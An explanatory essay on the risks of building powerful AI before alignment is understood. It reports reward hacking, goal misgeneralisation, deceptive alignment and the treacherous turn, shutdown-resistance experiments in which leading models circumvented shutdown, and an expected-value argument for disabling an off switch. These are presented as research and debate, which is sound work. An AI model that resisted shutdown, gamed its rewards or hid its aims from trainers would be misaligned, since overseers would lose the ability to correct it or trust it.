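# Is it dangerous to build powerful AI before its design problems are solved?

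## How AI is built without being fully understood, and why that might matter

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots and coding assistants, run on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. In a process called training, a computer automatically adjusts these numbers until the system's outputs score well, so a company can build a useful system without knowing how it produces those outputs. Some researchers think this makes the present pace of development dangerous, because a system capable of great harm could arrive before anyone knows how to build one that reliably avoids causing it. Others expect developers to find and fix faults as they go, or point out that societies have long lived with technology they only partly understood.

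Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A design problem is an open question about how to build a system that reliably does this, rather than how to make it more capable. One example is how to make a system what researchers call corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

### How a model is made

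A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a parameter or weight, and a large model has billions of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which developers arrive at their values. Pretraining comes first. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and for a language model the task is to assign a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. An error score called the loss is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability:

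L = −log p(actual next word)

For each parameter θ, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the parameter a small step, of a size set by η, in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

The training algorithm adjusts all the model's parameters together, moves on to more text, and repeats this for weeks or months across tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Although the training code doesn't mention grammar or facts, the resulting "base model" can produce grammatical sentences and recall many facts, because learning both helps it predict text.

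Developers then use post-training to shape the base model for use. They may continue training it on selected examples, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. The reward sometimes reflects human ratings of the model's answers and sometimes depends on a program that checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct.

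When a model is rewarded for a measurable outcome, it gets the reward however it reaches that outcome. For example, if a coding model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests, it can get the reward by writing a correct program or by writing one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

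Finally, developers may turn the model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. They connect it to tools such as a web browser or a memory store, and add software that feeds the result of each action back to the model before it produces the next one. An agent's actions partly determine what it encounters, so after enough of them it may be in circumstances unlike anything in its training. How a trained system behaves in such circumstances is called its generalisation, and most disagreement about AI safety is fundamentally about this.

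OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

### One score, different methods

A deliberately small experiment shows how much training can leave open. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets "true" or "false". Two different rules fit the training examples. A counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right.

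| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes |
| `(()` | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | true | false | no |

The million training strings included only kinds on which the two rules give the same answer, so a network could get a perfect score by following either rule. After training, all 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kinds, so they looked interchangeable on this test.

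Then the researchers tested the networks on 1,000 strings like `())(`. One group labelled nearly all of these true, as the counting rule would. Another tended to label them false, in line with the nesting rule. A small third group labelled strings based only on the first character, with an opening bracket meaning "true". These networks cannot have used that shortcut on the familiar strings, where it gets half of the false ones wrong, so their behaviour changed on the new strings.

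Nobody had decided which rule each network would learn. That depended on the number of layers, on a setting that discourages large parameters, and on random details such as each network's starting numbers. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting. The setting that discourages large parameters favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others, so an observer who believed that training finds "the simple rule" could not have predicted from that alone which rule a network would learn.

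Researchers disagree about how much the procedures that networks learn really differ. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that add numbers around a clock face with 59 hours, and found that small changes in set-up produced different procedures. Some networks in effect added two angles, while others averaged two points on the circle and found which slice of the circle the average fell in. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that these are versions of a single abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a map in the same order while storing it differently. If that holds widely, researchers have fewer methods to look for. That would help less with the bracket networks, which give opposite answers to the same question.

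### What "understanding" can mean

People who say that nobody understands AI, and people who call that an exaggeration, are often talking about different things.

Developers know the training procedure because they wrote the code, gathered the data and set the rewards. Outsiders know much less, since companies publish little about how they build their most advanced models. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares building AI to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, the designers of the small-scale bracket experiment knew every detail of the procedure but still had to run the test to learn which rule each network followed.

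Developers know only parts of a model's mechanism, meaning the computation inside the finished model that produces a given output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that developers only need to design the training process and that in almost all cases they do not understand what the network has learned to do internally. A developer can read every parameter in its own model, but there are billions of them, and a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated jobs. Interpretability, the research that looks inside trained models to find out how they produce their behaviour, has explained some isolated behaviours and some small networks. What researchers learn about one model may not carry over to a nearly identical one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares copies of a small language model that differ only in their random starting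 numbers. The copies learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words at about the same pace, but the parts that mattered most for this were in different layers in different copies.

Developers can predict some of what a system will do in new conditions. They can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, and behaviour they have measured tends to recur in similar conditions. Particular abilities are harder to predict. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues randomly scrambled the final layers of a small language model and retrained it, 80 times over on the same mixture of data. With one such mixture, some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while the rest almost never did. A model three times the size learned the format reliably from the same data, so some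 of this randomness may shrink as models grow. To find out how a model will behave in the world, companies mostly rely on observation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes laboratories giving a model a task and seeing what it does, much as one would test a person. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

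Researchers can predict what a network will do without knowing the mechanism behind it. Li and colleagues found that internal patterns in a network as it processed familiar strings indicated which rule it would probably apply to unfamiliar ones. Yet when they disabled one common type of pattern, the affected networks followed the nesting rule more closely than before, so the pattern was a good sign of the rule but did not produce it.

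Fortune (2025) reports that some experts dismiss the "black box" problem because human minds are opaque too, and people depend on one another every day. This is a fair reason to doubt that trust always requires understanding how something works. But people can predict one another fairly well because they have long experience with other people. It is much less clear that they can predict a new kind of AI system as well.

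### The argument in five steps

The case for thinking fast development dangerous runs as follows.

1. Developers can reach high capability without solving the design problems.
2. They cannot reach safety without solving them.
3. Capability is arriving first.
4. A system built this way may be harmful.
5. The harm may be too great or too fast to correct.

So fast development is dangerous.

Step 1 follows almost directly from how training works, since the score can go up whether or not anybody knows why.

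Step 2 needs more support. It rests on the idea that a safe system must behave acceptably in conditions nobody tested, and that good scores in tested conditions do not establish this, as the bracket networks illustrate. Establishing it would take a theory of safe design, knowledge of the mechanism or some other sound basis for prediction. The word "cannot" in this step is open to challenge, because engineers make many machines safe enough by testing them hard and surrounding them with safeguards. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that many researchers doubt this will be enough for highly agentic AI, partly because a system might deceive the people testing it.

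Speed matters to the argument only because of step 3, which concerns whether safety work or capability comes first. If safety work were comfortably ahead, fast progress in capability would raise no special alarm. Amodei describes this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and worries that interpretability may lose.

The usual argument for step 4, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise it, is that more capable systems are expected to pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Training may give them goals that conflict with human interests, and acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal. One objection, from AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is that "goal-directedness" is vague. Commercial pressure may well favour systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but perhaps not in the sense this argument needs. A weaker version of step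 4 can still hold, because a system can do damage without having goals of its own. It might have learned the wrong rule, like a network that learned to count when its job requires tracking nesting.

How much harm is at stake depends on step 5, which a shorter version of the argument leaves out. In *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, Grace, Young and Hart (2024) reason that people have mostly developed technology by understanding the relevant mechanisms, and that AI is an exception. They add that poorly understood systems are more likely to have unwanted effects, which may be catastrophic in powerful systems. They also record two objections. The first is that drug development seems to involve plenty of trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms, so AI may not be such an exception. The second is that an unusually risky technology need not put all of humanity at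 risk.

Defenders of step 5 answer that last objection in more than one way. Some point to the size of the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that after a catastrophe from which humanity can never recover, nobody can learn from the mistake. Others argue that the danger might come without warning. There might be a discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability that puts one AI system far ahead of all earlier ones. Or there might be a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough to succeed. Either would undercut the usual method of building something, seeing how it fails and repairing it.

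Someone can accept that building powerful AI this way is dangerous and still think things will probably go well. Accepting the danger also doesn't settle what to do. Amodei shares much of the concern but thinks people can only steer AI progress, not stop it. He would rather speed up interpretability research and use any lead over rival countries to give that research more time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, accepts all five steps and wants companies to stop building more powerful systems. People who favour testing and correcting AI as it develops, a common view inside the leading companies, mainly reject step 5, because they expect serious failures to appear first in forms mild enough to fix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", reject step 2. They think safety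 depends largely on the controls and institutions around a system, so it doesn't have to wait for a solution inside the model.

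## The early case: solve the theory before building the system

Between about 2008 and 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should work out the theory of a safe superintelligence before anybody builds one. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody had one to experiment on, so they mostly reasoned about what a very capable planner would do with a given goal.

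Yudkowsky (2006) opens his draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He says designers can fail philosophically, by choosing the wrong target, or technically, by building a machine that doesn't do what they expected once it leaves the conditions in which they tried it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal that an AI learn what makes people happy from their faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person and would never make such a silly mistake. But Yudkowsky was worried about what the machine would pursue, and a machine can understand exactly what its makers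 meant while pursuing something else.

### Why a capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous

The early authors expected the danger to come from machines' indifference to people rather than resentment. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue that people need scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for those resources. If it harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes, people would probably die out, even though it never aimed to kill them.

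Bostrom illustrated this with a paperclip example, which he explained in an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014). Suppose an AI has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in the world. If it is capable enough, it will turn everything it can reach into paperclips or machinery for making them. Asking for only ten may not help, because once the AI has made ten, it can still use more resources to become slightly surer of the count. If it has no other goal, it has no reason to stop.

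The machine would also be unlikely to correct its own goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want to kill people. In the same way, an AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself will usually keep the goals it has, which is good if its designers chose them well but very bad if they didn't.

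The institute therefore hoped for guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, while accepting that nobody could prove what would result. People inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have known that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but they might have confirmed that it searched for winning positions. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to give a similar assurance about a far more capable machine, even one that makes a million changes to its own code.

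### Why trial and error might fail

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Bostrom thought this might not work for superintelligence, because the transition might happen too fast and the machine might hide its faults.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he models the speed of improvement with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

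Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. People supply the effort at first, but later the system may supply most of it, so that the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and the system improves at a steady rate. An explosion therefore doesn't follow from the equation alone.

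*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his scenarios for how fast AI might go from human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the speed was hard to estimate and that the easiest improvements would come first, but they expected progress to be fast. They thought powerful AI depended on new software ideas, so by the time those ideas came, there might be more than enough computers to run many copies at high speed. They also saw no reason for progress to pause at the human level, since humans may be the least intelligent species capable of producing a technological civilisation.

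A fast takeoff could give one project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. If that project's system had the wrong goal, nobody could correct it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that self-reinforcing improvement would let one project take over, and debated the point with Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, adds that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, the improvements come mainly from the rest of the world, which is presumably advancing at a similar pace. By one estimate in that discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. One reader countered that Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that local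 rebels and disease had helped the Spanish a great deal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Much of this part of the early case therefore depends on how fast AI improves.

Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn challenges the assumption that faults will show up in testing. In a passage that appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which driverless vehicles crash less and military robots kill fewer bystanders as their software improves. People conclude, on good evidence, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new general-purpose system in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. Its behaviour gets better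 as it gets smarter, so they release it, and it turns on them. While it was weak, cooperation served its goal best, because its makers would have shut it down if it misbehaved.

A little probability theory shows what this does to testing. Let p be the chance, before any test, that a system is safe, and let m be the chance that an unsafe system would pass. If safe systems always pass, then after a pass:

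P(safe) = p / (p + (1 − p)m)

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe before testing, and safe systems always pass. If one in ten unsafe systems would also pass, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe to 91%. If every unsafe system would pass, because each behaves well whenever failure would mean shutdown, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the researchers run.

A treacherous turn can also happen without any early plan to deceive. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by being useful and charming, and every test correctly shows that it is both. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

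Under the formula, tests are worthless only if m is very close to 1, which means that unsafe systems would have to understand their situation and hide their aims without slips. The first ones to try might do it badly, so good behaviour can still be some evidence of safety. If it never were, no amount of it could reassure anyone, and any AI now in use might already be hiding its aims.

### What theory would add to testing

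In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned these worries into a research programme for the institute. They begin with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found this design in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

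Soares and Fallenstein take this as a warning that a powerful search may exploit features of the world that its designers left out of their model, so good behaviour in a test setting does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. But Bird and Layzell discovered the trick by running the search on real hardware and examining the result, and it did no harm. The early case holds only if a superintelligence differs in both respects, using strategies its programmers could not think to look for and making mistakes too damaging to learn from.

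In their view, the alternative to relying on tests is to understand exactly what problem a system should solve and why that system will solve it. They compare the task with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, then work backwards, choosing the best move for whichever side is to play. No computer can do this in full, but programmers can use the description to see what their shortcuts approximate. Without it, they would have little basis for trusting a shortcut.

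Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description of general intelligence. They accepted that nobody can explain why a practical system works until there is one to study, so they asked only for certain insights, rather than a complete theory, before building began. They thought people might otherwise build powerful systems long before having the tools to use them safely. They chose problems that few others were studying and that researchers could start on at once, and left out work they thought people could safely delegate to AI later.

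### The design problems

Some of the problems concern an agent that belongs to the world it models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that watches a stream of data and considers every computer program that might be producing it. Each program p starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

weight(p) = 2^(−length of p)

The learner drops programs that disagree with the data, so the simplest explanations that fit come to dominate. But this learner sits outside the world it observes, unlike a household robot. The robot's processor may draw power from the same fuse box as the appliances it controls, so flipping the wrong switch would shut it down. Soares and Fallenstein ask how such an agent should learn, given that it can only consider worlds that contain it, and how to score its performance. Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's scheme scores an agent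 by the reward signal it receives, which favours agents that seize control of the signal. For example, a robot that earns reward when its camera shows a tidy room could hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens.

Scoring what happens in the world raises another difficulty, called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a theory treats as real. Suppose the designers want an AI to increase the amount of diamond, and define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. The AI's model of the world may be a long program that predicts events accurately but has nothing labeled "atom", so somebody has to find the atoms in it. The AI may then replace its atomic model with a quantum one, and the definition no longer clearly matches anything in the model. Matching a definition to the model is presumably much harder for "flourishing humans" than for diamond.

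In decision theory, the puzzle is what an agent should mean by "what would happen if I did this". For example, two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed, so defecting always scores higher. But the programs are copies and will do the same thing, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. Cooperation looks better once the agent takes this into account. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for cases where the other program is a translation into another programming language, or matches only 98% of the time. They could point to work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who wrote programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove it is safe, without letting defectors exploit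 them.

Logical uncertainty arises because nobody has time to work out everything that follows from what they know. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory covers someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who does know the machine also knows where the ball will land. A real reasoner might have the full blueprint and still be unsure, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. An AI deciding whether a piece of software is safe to run is in the same position.

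Researchers have made the most progress here. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the institute published *Logical Induction*, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day an algorithm sets the price of a ticket that pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true. They proved that an algorithm can set these prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Its probabilities become consistent in the long run, and it can learn patterns well before it can prove them. For example, it gives each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about one in ten if no efficient method predicts the digit better. The algorithm is far too slow to use, so it resembles Shannon's account of chess more than a chess program.

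An AI may also have to trust a smarter successor, perhaps an improved version of itself. It can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because a successor whose every move it could predict would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Results descending from Kurt Gödel's work show that formal logic does not allow the AI to justify this trust by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. A system that endorsed all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions, and logical inductors help somewhat because they come to trust their own later probabilities.

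Designers will make mistakes, so they also need an agent that lets them correct it. The institute's test case is a shutdown button. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if somebody presses the button. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of a press, leaving the button alone is worth 70 units on average and disabling it is worth 100, so it disables the button. If the designers offer 200 units for being shut down, it presses the button itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the AI with exactly what it would lose, here 100 units, so that it has no reason to interfere. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as only a partial answer. One drawback is that an AI that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed also has no reason to repair it when it breaks.

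They argue that punishing deception is not a solution either, because an agent could learn to deceive in ways that fall outside the definition. An instruction to have little effect on the world has a similar problem, because even storing a memory changes the world physically, and whatever the AI tells its programmers will influence what they do.

The remaining problem is value specification. A superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the land with robotic laboratories and kidnap people for experiments. Its makers meant "without doing anything bad", but nobody knows how to write that down in full, so Soares and Fallenstein want a system that learns what people value. But if it learns only from scenes of happy people labelled good and suffering people labelled bad, the simplest rule that fits may favour human-shaped objects that imitate happiness. A better system would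 notice when its examples fit more than one rule and ask which was meant. It would also have to care about the answer, because understanding an intention doesn't guarantee following it. People understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. Today's language models understand human intentions much better than anything available in 2014, though researchers disagree about how much of the early case this answers.

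### How strong is the shutdown problem?

The early case would be much weaker if people could reliably switch off a misbehaving AI. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asks whether existing arguments show that they couldn't. He focuses on the most important cases, where an AI's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad and people ask it to stop.

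The usual informal argument is that most agents will avoid shutdown because they need to survive to achieve almost any goal. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, that one of them might be to respect what people want, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of the others. The argument therefore needs further claims about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them.

Experiments are of limited help. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. When told to put shutdown above everything else, Grok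 4 still resisted 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think we can learn much about a catastrophe from one task in which nothing serious was at stake. He has a point, though it is a little unsettling that compliance depended on such careful wording.

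Thorstad also examines two mathematical versions. Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent it from being pressed. Under six assumptions, he proves that the agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation because it gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. An agent that cares about human wishes will also mind disobeying, just as a dog that likes to eat rubbish may still drop it when told to.

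Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that training fixes what an agent values only in the situations it has met, and that every set of values consistent with training is equally likely. In an unfamiliar situation, each set that favours shutting down then has an equally likely counterpart that favours some other lasting state. With nine such states, the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most about one in ten, provided it cares enough about the distant future.

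Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake, for example, still knows not to steal it. The results from the bracket networks suggest that both sides are partly right. On unfamiliar strings, the networks' answers were far from random, and nearly all the networks followed one of a few recognisable rules, but a perfect record in training did not determine which rule a network followed.

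Thorstad's replies to Thornley depend on the agent caring at least somewhat about what people want. He considers this a modest assumption, because an AI can be far from perfectly obedient and still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Soares and Fallenstein count such concern among the things designers have yet to secure. They note that even an agent that is uncertain about human values and learns them by watching people would have an incentive to resist changes to its learning method if that method were flawed. Thorstad has therefore shown that the shutdown argument is incomplete and can't support the early case alone, but not that an advanced AI would be easy to switch off.

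His other complaint is about cost. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. They score this neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths l:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two possible lengths, the score is highest when the agent chooses each half the time. In Thorstad's example, an agent playing a game collects coins for two moves, or for five if it presses a button first. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins are waiting, so there is no limit to how many it could miss. Cullen and colleagues know about this trade-off. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely shutdown resistance is, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established that.

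### What became of the programme

A more general objection is that theory and capability may have to develop together. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, and a theory written in 2014 might describe idealised features that real systems turn out not to have. Soares and Fallenstein agree that practice has often come before theory, but answer that this order is too risky when mistakes can kill people. They add that even an idealised theory gives designers concepts for judging practical methods. They also concede that progress on their problems could make AI generally more capable, so the work might speed up the development of the powerful AI it was meant to prepare for.

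Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed the programme in 2017. He thought its theory was fairly unlikely to apply to the first advanced systems, and noted that it had persuaded few AI researchers. He found it more promising to train systems to learn from how people reason and judge. He offered this as a personal and uncertain view, and he thought well of the institute's researchers. AI development since then mostly supports his doubt about applicability, because companies reached today's capabilities by training neural networks without settling the questions about decision theory or self-trust. This fits the warning that capability might arrive before the theory, but it doesn't show whether the theory was ever necessary.

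The institute has mostly lost hope of finishing the theory before powerful AI is built, and it now wants to delay such systems. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had favoured research over regulation, partly because the benefits of AI and the competition to build it would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. In 2018 the institute announced new lines of research that it would mostly keep private, and in 2020 it began to move away from them because progress had been slow. By 2024 it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its later essay *The Problem* states that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development.

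## The later case: trained systems may acquire aims nobody chose

Soares and Fallenstein asked how designers could write down a goal that was safe to give a very capable machine. Developers of neural networks reward behaviour rather than specify a goal directly, and training finds parameters that produce that behaviour. So from about 2016 many researchers worried that a system might come to pursue something its makers never chose, because pursuing it happened to score well.

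### How the wrong aim can get full marks

Different aims can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, and when they do, developers can't tell from the score which aim the system has acquired. They find out only when it reaches a situation where those aims lead to different actions.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a human example in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". The parents can't easily tell the two lessons apart, because a child who has learned either one won't steal while they are watching.

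An AI might pick up aims that are harder to recognise. In an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and most likely a jumble of such things. Any of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn. If the AI became much more capable, it might find better ways to get bright colours than painting barns.

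The word "aim" needn't imply feelings. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, count a system as having a goal if it consistently chooses its actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They illustrate this with PlaNet, an agent that considers many possible sequences of actions. It uses one learned model to predict the states that each sequence would lead to, ŝ₁ to ŝ_H, and another, r̂, to estimate how much reward each state would bring:

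score of a plan = r̂(ŝ₁) + r̂(ŝ₂) + … + r̂(ŝ_H)

The agent then favours the plans with the highest scores. If r̂ is wrong, improving the agent's predictions can make matters worse, because the agent gets better at reaching outcomes nobody wanted. Language models have no separate part labelled r̂. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could learn to do something similar internally, but they regard how far existing networks do this as an open question.

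### A bad score, and a good score badly learned

Sometimes the score used in training rewards something other than what the trainers want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an AI whose trainers wanted it to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. Suppose each block is worth one point and the full course has 20 blocks, but the boat can also circle through a group of three every ten seconds because they keep reappearing. After five minutes of circling, it would have 90 points, far more than it would get for finishing. The real AI learned to do much the same thing, driving in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

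Rewarding whatever people approve of removes the crudest mistakes of this kind, but it can introduce others. Ngo and colleagues mention a simulated claw whose trainers rewarded it when it seemed to have grasped a ball. It learned to put itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.

In other cases the score is exactly right and the system still learns the wrong thing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. The most it could earn was therefore

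boxes opened = min(number of keys, number of boxes)

In training there were always more boxes than keys. With three keys and ten boxes, for example, every key is worth collecting, so an agent that pursues keys for their own sake gets a perfect score. When the researchers then gave the agent more keys than boxes, such as ten keys and three boxes, it competently went on collecting keys it had no use for. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The bracket networks that learned to count were in a similar position, since every label in their training data was correct.

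Better rewards would help with the boat, but the key collector needs more varied training, or somebody who can look inside it and see what it is pursuing. Ngo and colleagues add a case that neither better rewards nor more varied training clearly fixes. A system might learn to pursue the reward signal itself, for example by trying to raise the number its supervisor records. That aim would score well under any reward function, even a perfect one.

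Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb for predicting which aims a system will learn is that, other things being equal, training favours those that go along with reward most consistently. This gives some grounds for concern about two aims, convincing people and acquiring resources. If human raters share a false belief, a system gets more reward for being convincing than for being right. And because many tasks require money, computing power or other resources, training on a wide range of tasks may repeatedly reward acquiring them.

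### How a wrong aim might protect itself

A system that has the wrong aim and understands its own situation might behave well because doing so serves that aim. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, with an explanation of how training could produce one.

Suppose an agent could gain one unit of what it wants at each step by misbehaving. Training lasts 100 steps, and the agent then works unsupervised for 1,000. An agent that looks only one step ahead misbehaves at once, so training changes it. An agent that looks further ahead can see that if it misbehaved now, training would change its aim and it would lose the later 1,000 units, so it behaves well throughout training. Training then reinforces its aim, because the aim led to the good behaviour.

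This requires the agent to know that it is in training and what its trainers want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists such awareness as a precondition for the danger. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own nature and training, though using such facts to scheme would take much more than knowing them. The agent also needs a long-term aim and must avoid detection. Carlsmith thinks this combination is fairly specific and isn't sure how common it will be, especially as developers will be looking for it.

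### Losing control gradually

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure that begins with AI making people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, doubts that one malicious system will take its makers by surprise.

Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between tasks that have a quick measure of success and tasks that don't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her can't do this, because there is no quick way to measure success. Police forces might use AI to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, and end up hiding their own failures and pressuring people not to complain. Investors who want to do good might be surrounded by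 advisers skilled at convincing them that they are.

At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to help find and fix these problems too, and would have to judge that AI by something they could measure. Many people really would be getting richer, so even well-informed observers might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

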